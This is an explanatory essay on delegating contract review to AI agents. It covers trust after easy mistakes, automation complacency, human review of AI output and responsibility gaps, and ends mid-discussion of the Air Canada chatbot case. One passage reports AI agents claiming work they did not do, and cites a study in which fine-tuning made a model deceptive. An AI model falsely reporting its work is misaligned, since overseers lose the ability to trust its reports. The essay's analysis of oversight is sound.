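Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked people to look for targets with the help of an automated aid. When the aid missed easy targets, people trusted it less even on difficult ones, where they needed its help, and disagreed with it more often. They also performed worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult targets.

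This reaction usually makes sense with people because their skills tend to go together. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People also usually learn the easy parts of a profession first. A lawyer who can untangle a merger agreement can nearly always find a renewal clause, so one who misses a clause in bold type probably can't be trusted with the merger.

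Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of thinking the Ability Model. It is similar to the models that standardised test designers use, which give each person an ability level and each question a difficulty level. Success on a hard question is strong evidence of high ability because weak candidates rarely manage it, and failure on an easy question is strong evidence of low ability because good candidates rarely fail it. Failure on a hard question is much weaker evidence of low ability, since many good candidates fail it too.

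The model can also mislead us about people. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of a non-native speaker who makes basic grammar mistakes. A native speaker may take these as a sign of poor education, because such mistakes would be a bad sign in someone who grew up speaking the language.

### How much one easy mistake should count

Suppose the manager is 80% sure that her new colleague is competent at hard contracts. A competent person misses something as obvious as the renewal clause in 1% of contracts, and an incompetent one in 20%.

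Imagine 1,000 such reviewers with one contract each. The 800 competent ones make 8 easy mistakes between them, and the other 200 make 40. Only 8 of the 48 mistakes come from competent reviewers, so after one easy mistake the manager's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.17.

She is right to keep the merger agreement away from this colleague, at least until she knows more.

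Now suppose the delegate is an AI agent, and that even one that is very good at hard contracts makes easy mistakes 10% of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, 1,000 agents would make 120 easy mistakes, 80 of them from competent agents, so the manager's confidence should fall only to 0.67.

| | Colleague | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mistakes if competent at hard contracts | 1% | 10% |
| Easy mistakes if not | 20% | 20% |
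| Confidence in competence before any mistake | 80% | 80% |
| After one easy mistake | 17% | 67% |
| After two | 1% | 50% |
| Expected rate of easy mistakes, before the first | 4.8% | 12% |
| Expected rate of easy mistakes, after the first | 16.8% | 13.3% |

The last two rows show that the agent's mistake still matters. The mistake is weak evidence about how the agent handles mergers, but the manager should expect the agent to keep missing obvious clauses in about one contract in eight. She should have expected nearly as many misses before the mistake, so she learns little from it. The colleague's mistake changes her expectations much more, and afterwards she should even expect the colleague to do slightly worse than the agent at easy work.

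The row for two mistakes applies only if the mistakes are independent. If the agent always overlooks whatever is on the first page, the manager learns almost nothing new about its work on mergers from a second missed clause there.

The conclusion also depends on how often incompetent agents make easy mistakes. If they did so 60% of the time, one easy mistake would lower a manager's confidence in the agent to 40%. A manager who excuses every lapse as normal for AI systems assumes that good and bad agents make easy mistakes about equally often, and she needs test results to support that assumption.

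The agent also differs from simpler tools. A working pocket calculator never gets a sum wrong, so a single wrong answer shows that it is broken. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that algorithms will be perfect, which leads people to treat any error as proof of a basic fault. That is sensible with calculators, but the manager's experience of both calculators and colleagues encourages her to read too much into an AI agent's mistake on an easy task.

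However, reacting more strongly to failures than to successes isn't in itself a bias. If a good delegate succeeds 90% of the time and a poor one 60%, each success multiplies the odds that the delegate is good by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while each failure divides them by 0.4/0.1, or 4. It therefore takes more than three successes to make up for one failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an automated aid's failures affected people's trust more than its correct recommendations did, which is how a sensible observer would respond in this example.

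### What success at hard work shows

The same reasoning applies to successes. Suppose competent delegates get hard contracts right 70% of the time and others 20% of the time. If the manager's delegate gets three hard contracts right in a row, she can now be over 99% sure that the delegate, whether a colleague or an agent, is competent at hard contracts.

This lowers the expected rate of easy mistakes from 4.8% to 1.1% for the colleague, but only from 12% to about 10% for the agent. The agent's rate can't fall below 10%, however many mergers it handles well, because on these assumptions even the best agents miss obvious things in one contract in ten.

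When firms hire people, they infer from success on hard tasks that a candidate can also do easy ones. An interviewer gives a lawyer a difficult problem and doesn't check whether she can read a date, since anyone who solves the problem can almost certainly do that too. If a vendor shows a manager its agent analysing a complicated merger, the demonstration is good evidence that the agent can analyse complicated mergers, but the manager should still test it on renewal dates.

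### Expecting AI to fail as people do

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people apply the Ability Model to AI. They used 414 questions from an international school maths test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, better than the average adult, but it failed about as often on questions people found easy as on those they found hard.

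Participants expected the tool to struggle where people struggle, giving it about a 90% chance of answering the easiest questions correctly and 65% for the hardest. Their confidence fell more when it failed an easy question than when it failed a hard one, and rose more when it got a hard question right than when it got an easy one right. The effect was clearer for successes than for failures.

A longer experiment showed how this could lead to bad delegation. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a question to a human or to the AI, and learned each time whether the answer was right. The researchers chose the questions so that people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each. The best policy was to give the easy questions to the human and the hard ones to the AI. If half the questions are of each kind, this gives a 72% success rate, compared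 with 66% for giving everything to the AI.

When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up delegating everything to it, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The human-like presentation seems to have encouraged people to assume that an AI that is good at hard questions must also be better at easy ones. A firm that gives its agent a name and a job title may make this mistake more likely.

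Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment in which they showed parents wrong answers from Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install it, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the one about baby food is stranger. Among parents who saw the stranger kind of error, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable kind.

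The researchers consider this extra loss of trust unwarranted because Dewey usually answers well, but the parents saw only its failures and couldn't know that. If worse chatbots generally make stranger mistakes, it was reasonable for the parents to infer that Dewey was a bad one, even though they were wrong. The experiment shows that people care how human an error looks, but it doesn't show that caring about this is foolish.

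In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise across many subjects. They asked people how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. In a pilot survey, most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no change of mind, so they focused on pairs that were more likely to produce one and collected 18,972 examples. They then trained a program to predict when people would change their minds. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

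They argue that a more capable model can be worse in use if it misleads people about where it will succeed. In their example, one model can answer only arithmetic questions, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who sees what the weaker model can do gives it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. If she assumes that the stronger model can do all maths and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

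Vafa and colleagues found signs of this when they compared eight AI models with people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 ranked first if users required a 50% chance of a correct answer, but last if they required 99%. However, the gaps at 99% were small, and the comparison used the program's estimates of what people would believe.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found more agreement between people and AI than Dreyfuss and Raux did. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But there was no level of difficulty at which users could safely trust even the larger models to make no mistakes. In a separate document, Zhou and colleagues collected examples of similar problems in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though they describe the examples as anecdotal.

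Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are out of date. Newer evidence is less direct. METR's time horizons work only because AI models generally succeed less often at software tasks that take people longer, so human effort is a useful guide to difficulty in that field. But agents still fail at some easy tasks, such as refunding the right amount in the Princeton study's airline tests.

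A good current agent may well get easy work wrong less than 10% of the time. If the true rate were 3%, one such mistake would lower the manager's confidence from 80% to 38%, rather than to 67%. As agents improve at easy work, a single mistake on it becomes a better reason to doubt them.

### Allowing for noise in people

The fall to 17% for the colleague depends on competent people making such mistakes only 1% of the time. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that professional judgement varies far more than organisations realise. Executives at one insurance company expected two of its underwriters to differ by about 10% when setting a premium for the same case, but the typical difference was 55%.

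That figure measures differences between people, but the manager wants to know how much one colleague varies from day to day. Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) asked seven experienced software professionals to estimate how long sixty tasks would take. Over three months, the professionals estimated six of the tasks twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average.

Evidence about how well people guess the length of a project doesn't show how often good lawyers miss a clause in bold type, because guessing is harder. But if tiredness and interruptions made competent reviewers miss such a clause in 5% of contracts, one miss would lower the manager's confidence in her colleague's competence only to 50%. Before concluding that her colleague is incompetent, she should find out whether the colleague had been up all night with a sick child.

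People's inconsistency is also harder to notice than an agent's. The manager can run an agent on the same contract ten times in a morning, whereas a colleague would remember the contract and might resent the test. The manager may therefore be comparing the agent's measured inconsistency with an overestimate of the colleague's consistency.

### Mistakes, betrayals and second chances

An error can also be evidence about honesty. If the colleague didn't understand a clause, she can study, but if she wrote "looks fine" without opening the contract, the manager has to wonder about her other reviews.

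People seem to dislike betrayal even more than the losses it causes. In "Trust, Risk and Betrayal" (2004), Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser offered participants a guaranteed payment of 10 or a gamble that paid 15 if it went well and 8 if it didn't. The gamble pays more on average if the chance of success is above 29%. Participants wanted a chance of about a third before they would gamble on a random draw, but just over a half when the result depended on another person who could gain by letting them down.

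This result suggests that people should be more willing to rely on a tool than on a person with the same success rate, because a tool can't betray them. That is the opposite of algorithm aversion, although the experiment used a lottery rather than a tool that seemed to make decisions.

Betrayal is also hard to forgive for practical reasons. In "Removing the Shadow of Suspicion" (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues had people assess an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Some heard that the applicant hadn't understood the tax rules, and others heard that the applicant had done it deliberately to please a client. An apology restored trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when it was about integrity.

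The researchers' explanation resembles the reasoning about easy mistakes. Competent people sometimes perform badly, so an applicant who admits to a gap in her knowledge can still be a good accountant. People think honest accountants don't cheat, so a single admission of cheating can outweigh years of good conduct.

Sarah Sebo and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment in which a robot broke a promise to people during a competitive game. The robot presented this as a failure of either competence or integrity, and then either apologised or denied it. People were most likely to retaliate when the robot presented it as a failure of integrity and then denied it, even though the same response had helped the human applicants. However, the players had seen the robot break its promise, while Kim and colleagues' participants had only an accusation to judge by. The result may therefore show that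 people dislike obviously false denials from humans and robots alike.

AI agents sometimes report work they haven't done. If a colleague did this once, her manager would distrust all her reports. It is less clear that the manager should distrust all of an agent's reports, since the false one might come from a narrow fault, such as losing track of long lists of files. But training a model to misbehave in one task can also make it misbehave in others. In "Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to some questions unrelated to code. One false report is therefore a good reason to check the agent's other reports against its logs, even if nobody thinks it meant to deceive.

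If the vendor says it has fixed the fault, the manager can test the claim. Suppose the agent used to make a certain mistake in 10% of contracts, the vendor says the rate is now 1%, and the manager thinks there is an even chance that the fix worked. Each correct review multiplies the odds that it worked by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1, so she needs 31 correct reviews in a row to be 95% sure. She can run that test in an afternoon if she has suitable contracts with known answers. A colleague might take months to review 31 contracts, and the manager would have to decide much sooner whether to believe the colleague's promise to take more care.

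## Whether checking the work makes up for unreliability

The manager might start using the agent before she knows whether it is reliable. It could draft every review, and she would approve each draft before it left the office. If she caught every mistake, a bad draft would only take up the time she spent reading and correcting it. She wouldn't need to settle whether anyone can trust a tool, or what a missed renewal clause shows about it. She would have read every review and could answer for it. The agent's draft might also cover a clause she would have overlooked.

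### When a check is cheap

If the agent reports that clause 14 makes the firm's liability unlimited, the manager can check clause 14 in a minute. If it reports that a sixty-page contract contains nothing dangerous, she has to read all sixty pages to confirm this, which is the job she was trying to hand over. She can therefore catch false alarms quickly, but finding omissions can take as long as doing the whole review.

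She can make some omissions easier to see, for instance by having the agent list every clause by number with a line on what it does, so that a skipped clause leaves a gap in the numbering. But this won't help if the agent lists a clause and misunderstands it.

The check also has to come before the damage. Tomašev and colleagues say that how much oversight a task needs depends partly on how easily people can verify it and how easily they can undo it. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so it hardly matters who wrote it. Open-ended research is hard to check, and nobody can take back a financial trade or an email to a customer. A draft contract review is harmless until someone signs the contract, so the manager can check it before then. If an agent negotiates with suppliers by email, she has to approve each message to catch mistakes in time.

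Human approval works well when checking is much quicker than doing the work, mistakes are visible, and nothing irreversible happens before the check. It also requires a person who can still check the work after months of approving drafts.

### What happens to the person who checks

By the early 1980s, many industrial plants ran on automatic control while an operator watched for faults. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement could make the operator's problems worse. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails, and both tasks are harder than they seem.

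Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, but after a long period of only watching, he may overshoot in both directions like a beginner. He will also have to step in when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than routine operation. Bainbridge added that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. The first operators of automated plants had run them by hand, but their successors would never have had that practice.

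Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, a company often installs an automatic system because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. She knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there.

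Much of this applies to contract review. If the agent handles the ordinary contracts and passes the strange ones to the manager, she gets the hardest work and less of the routine reading that taught her to recognise a strange one. A trainee who has only ever approved the agent's drafts may never learn to do so. Unlike a plant operator, who may have only seconds to respond, the manager can put a contract aside for a few days, but she still loses practice.

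Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, raises a similar concern and argues that delegating to AI agents is legitimate only if people keep the practical ability, as well as the formal right, to supervise and revise the work. The argument is conceptual and does not estimate how quickly people who use agents lose their skills.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Similarly, the manager could review one contract in ten herself before looking at the agent's draft. If a full review takes seven hours, this adds an average of 42 minutes per contract. It keeps her in practice and helps her learn what the agent misses, since she isn't starting from its draft.

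### Why people stop noticing

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people supervise an imperfect system while doing other work. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

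After about twenty minutes, people using the system with constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people using the variable one. When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very well, whether or not the system's reliability varied. The problem therefore seems to arise when people have other work and the tool's performance gives them no reason to keep checking it. Both conditions are present in an office. The manager may check the tool's work carefully in a quiet hour set aside for it but badly between two meetings.

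Changes in a system's reliability over time kept people alert in this experiment. The constant systems included poor ones, so the result doesn't quite show that a good tool is harder to supervise than a bad one, though people sometimes read it that way. Even the erratic agent from the earlier example, with its 90% chance of getting any contract right, would count as constant, because it would be about as unreliable in June as in January.

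A better reason to expect trouble with a good tool is that its mistakes are rare, which makes each one easier to miss. Suppose the manager spends half an hour checking each of 1,000 drafts. If the agent is right 90% of the time, she finds mistakes often and misses a fifth of them. If it is right 99% of the time, she gets bored and misses half of them, or even four fifths.

| Agent's success rate | Share of mistakes she misses | Mistakes that get through | Hours of checking per mistake caught |
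|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 20 | 6.25 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 100 |
| 99% | 80% | 8 | 250 |

The better agent is much harder to supervise, but the firm still signs fewer bad contracts with it. That would be true even if she stopped checking, because the better agent makes only ten mistakes. This would change if she had checked the worse agent exceptionally well, missing fewer than a tenth of its mistakes, or if the better agent's rare mistakes were more serious.

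The last column is a bigger problem for the proposal. If an average missed mistake wastes 70 hours, as in the earlier formula, spending 100 hours to catch one isn't worthwhile. The manager should then read only the contracts in which a mistake could be ruinous. As the tool improves, approving everything becomes more tedious and a worse use of her time.

### When an aid is worse than none

If a tool is unreliable enough, people may do better without it even if they check its work. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of experiments on automated aids that diagnose problems or give warnings. They estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time leaves people worse off than no aid.

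Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. From 12 studies they estimated a threshold of 65%, but the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes evidence that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. People also neglect good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with help from an aid that gave an answer and showed how certain it was. The aid was accurate enough to be right about 93% of the time if both answers were equally common, but participants made poor use of it. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than people and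 the aid did.

The threshold also depends on what counts as a right answer. Rein and colleagues assessed a program that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. It was comfortably above the threshold if they gave it credit for every time it correctly gave no warning, but below the threshold if they didn't. Similarly, if one clause in a sixty-clause contract is dangerous, an agent that flags nothing is right about 59 clauses, or 98%. The manager can't compare her agent with a 70% threshold until she has decided how to score it, and she mostly needs to know how many of the dangerous clauses it finds.

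### Experiments on people and AI together

When a person sees an AI system's answer and makes the final decision, the result can be worse than if one of them had decided alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

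The result depended on which was the stronger party. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

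Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the manager's approval is most useful while she is still better than the agent at reviewing contracts. But a firm has most reason to delegate once the agent is better, when her corrections may introduce more mistakes than they remove.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they tested AI systems that predate today's agents. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Results were significantly better when people produced something open-ended, such as text or images, which is closer to contract drafting. The experiments also measured average performance, so we can learn little from them about the value of a checker who spoils ten trivial answers but prevents one disaster.

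Two of the findings still matter for designing an approval process. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did better. Their combined results were slightly positive but too uncertain to show a gain. Sending all German contracts to the lawyer in Munich divides the work this way, so the manager doesn't have to decide each time whether to overrule the agent.

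### What happened when developers had to check

Most evidence from real workplaces comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen set of the tasks, and those tasks took 19% longer than the others. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

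The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The 9% excludes time spent writing instructions and waiting for suggestions they then rejected. Becker and colleagues consider the AI's low reliability one of five likely reasons for the slowdown. Another is the developers' familiarity with their own code, so the result may not apply to people working on something new to them.

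The tools have improved since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among developers who had taken part before, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

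The first trial's 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as an estimate of how AI affects developers' speed. The gap between the developers' own estimates and the measured times is still a warning to the manager. If she wants to know whether having an agent draft the work and a person approve it saves time, she should measure it.

When a tool saves a lot of work, reviewers have more to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that another developer normally reviews. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3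 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide trends, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 46% to AI use, though they can't be sure of the exact size because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

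Reviewers as a group were doing more careful work than before, but the amount of code grew much faster, so these percentages could make them look lazy. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later about 310. If the percentages apply to those totals, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

It isn't clear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in. Perhaps the AI-written code was good, the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or many of the old human reviews found little. But developers reverse a change only after noticing something wrong with it. He and colleagues warn that their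 measures miss some defects and any code that will be hard to maintain, so they claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

In organisation theory, a manager's span of control is the number of people she can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues think firms need to establish the equivalent for agents, which is how many one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. If the contract manager can properly check eight reviews a day, buying an agent that drafts sixty doesn't raise that number.

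### What record would justify checking less

A manager also checks a colleague's work less over time, but normally because the colleague has built up a good record. At the software company, human review seems to have decreased mainly because there was too much to read.

People who use agents relax their supervision with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, much as a manager does with a colleague she knows. However, people who keep using a tool may differ from those who give up, and more interruptions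 don't show that users catch the mistakes that matter. Someone who watches an agent while doing other work is also in much the same position as Parasuraman's participants.

A track record can justify removing supervision only if it comes from work the agent did alone. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's September 2026 figures show that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A success rate that includes such help is good evidence of how the agent and its supervisor perform together, but not of how the agent would perform alone.

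The agent's record of checked work also has to be long. If an agent completes n independent reviews without a mistake, the manager can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. She therefore needs 300 clean reviews to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If her own checks miss a fifth of mistakes, 300 apparently clean reviews show only that the rate is below about 1.25%. Reviews that she forwarded unread don't count, even if nobody has complained about them yet.

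A colleague who reviews ten contracts a week would need almost six years to complete 3,000. Managers trust colleagues sooner than that because they have other evidence. They have heard the colleague explain her reasoning, they know that people who review hard contracts well usually review easy ones well too, and they expect her to speak up when she is unsure. With an agent, managers have to replace much of this evidence with tests on thousands of old contracts with known answers, and repeat the tests after every update.

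With such a record, she could move from checking every contract to checking a random one in ten. Suppose an update then makes the agent fail on 10% of contracts, and she still catches four fifths of the mistakes in those she reviews. Her chance of catching a mistake in any given contract is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.8%, so on average the agent will have handled 125 contracts, including 12 or 13 bad ones, by the time she discovers the problem. If she had checked every contract, she would have discovered it after an average of 12 or 13, of which only one or two were bad.

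An agent that handles sixty contracts a day would finish 125 in about two days, while a colleague who handles ten a week would take three months. The manager would learn of the agent's decline much sooner, but the firm might already have signed a dozen bad contracts. That is tolerable if the mistakes are wrong filing dates, which she can correct later. If the mistakes are in clauses that could bankrupt the firm, she should keep reading every contract before anyone signs it, however good the agent's record is.

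## Who answers when a tool fails

Sooner or later a bad contract will get past both the agent and the manager. Suppose it has an unlimited liability clause and the firm has to pay £1 million. If a colleague had reviewed the contract, the board would know whom to question first. Because an agent reviewed it, the board could question the manager who approved the review, the executive who bought the software or the vendor that built it, and each has a reason to blame the others. Some philosophers think that in certain cases none of them would deserve blame.

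### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in "The responsibility gap" (2004). He had in mind machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour well enough and control it.
2. Nobody has enough foresight or control over some learning machines. The maker didn't write the rules that the machine now follows, and the operator can't inspect or change them.
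3. The machine can't be responsible for anything.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines cause.

Matthias didn't think society could simply give up such machines, but Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that it should do so in war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who may have warned the army that the weapon could choose badly and who built it to make choices they hadn't programmed. It would also be unfair to blame the commander who sent it into battle, if the weapon really picks its own targets. And nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting justly requires someone we can fairly hold responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

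Without that extra premise, the argument shows only that no one is to blame for some harms, which is also true of harm caused by lightning.

For office work, the argument's weak point is its claim about foresight. A manager who has tested her agent knows that about one review in ten is wrong, even though she can't foresee that it will misread clause 14 of a particular contract. Someone who drops bricks off a roof without looking can't foresee whom he will hit either, and nobody thinks this excuses him. Whoever chooses to take an unreasonable risk is responsible for the result. The argument still holds when everybody tested the agent properly, took sensible precautions and was unlucky, or when the agent failed in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

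### Four replies

Johannes Himmelreich, in "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), argued that commanders do have control. A commander decides whether to send the weapon, and the harm depends on that decision. Officers have never chosen where each of their soldiers aims, yet we hold them responsible for what they order. This is a good answer about control, but it leaves open the question of foresight, because a commander could control whether harm occurs without having any reason to expect it.

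Sebastian Köhler made a similar point about users in "Instrumental Robots" (2020), a reply to Sven Nyholm. Nyholm had suggested that a person supervising an AI system acts together with it, so we should use theories of shared action to decide who is responsible. Köhler thought that people use such systems as instruments, even when the systems make choices of their own. A man who sets his dog on a trespasser doesn't share the blame with the dog. A manager who has an agent review her firm's contracts is in much the same position, though the comparison is less helpful if the agent does something unrelated to her purposes.

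In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard denied that there is a gap. He thought people find one because they look for a single culprit who meets every condition for blame. In his view, holding someone responsible is a loose collection of practices, which he separated using Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. The board can ask the manager for her reasons, make the vendor pay, and correct or withdraw the agent. Tigard thought some of these practices could sensibly apply even to the machine.

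This won't satisfy a follower of Strawson. The owner of the small firm that an agent dropped by mistake might get all of this without anyone admitting to having treated him carelessly, perhaps because nobody had treated him that way.

In "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022), John Danaher accepted that responsibility gaps exist and argued that people should welcome some of them when every option wrongs somebody. If two patients need the last ventilator, the doctor who chooses may feel guilty for years, and one of the families may hate her. Letting a machine choose could spare people some of that. The argument is humane but narrow. A contract review is hardly ever a tragic choice, and the supplier in the example suffered from an ordinary mistake. An organisation could also call any unpopular decision tragic so that its managers didn't have to answer for it.

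More recent writers are less worried about the strict version of the problem. Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that AI raises no concern about responsibility that older technologies didn't. He accepts that the gap exists but doesn't think it is a reason against using AI. Carefully maintained brakes sometimes fail too, and people live with accidents that are nobody's fault.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have a more practical concern. They warn that when AI agents pass work on to other agents, responsibility may spread so widely along the chain that nobody can tell who is culpable. Suppose the manager's agent sends a German contract to a translation agent, which gets its legal terms from a third company's agent, and somewhere along the way "unlimited" becomes "limited". Someone may well have been careless, but three vendors can each produce a log showing that their agent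 processed what it received, and the manager may never find out which of them to blame. Philosophers would not call this a responsibility gap, but it is just as frustrating for the manager and likely to be more common.

### Too much blame, or none

Organisations can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish described one way this happens in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

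In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, alone at the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was in control, and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

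A moral crumple zone requires a mismatch between an operator's blame and her control, so Vasquez could be in one even though she wasn't innocent. Uber had given her the kind of long, uneventful watch that Bainbridge warned about.

The manager who approves sixty reviews a day risks a similar fate. Her firm can truthfully say that a named person approved every contract. Whether it is fair to hold her responsible depends on whether she has the time to read the reviews, the knowledge to spot their errors, and the authority to stop using the agent. If she lacks any of these, her signature mainly protects whoever set the target of sixty from blame.

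Dan Davies described the opposite failure in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). He calls it an accountability sink, an arrangement that separates a decision from anyone who could change it. On Davies's account, people are accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. A passenger who has lost her seat on an overbooked flight can shout at the gate attendant, but the attendant didn't write the policy and can't alter it, and the people who wrote it won't hear her. Davies gives a grim example from 1999, when airline staff at Schiphol airport followed instructions and put 440 squirrels into a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers.

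Accountability sinks existed long before AI, and organisations often like them because hearing every complaint is expensive. An AI agent makes a very effective one. If the supplier's owner phones and is told that "the system" dropped him, the employee may be telling the truth and may have no way to reinstate him. The firm could fix this without improving the agent by giving someone the power to reverse the agent's decisions and giving the supplier that person's phone number.

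### What courts and legislatures have done

Courts can make someone pay for a tool's mistake without settling the philosophical question of who is responsible. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the site gave the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

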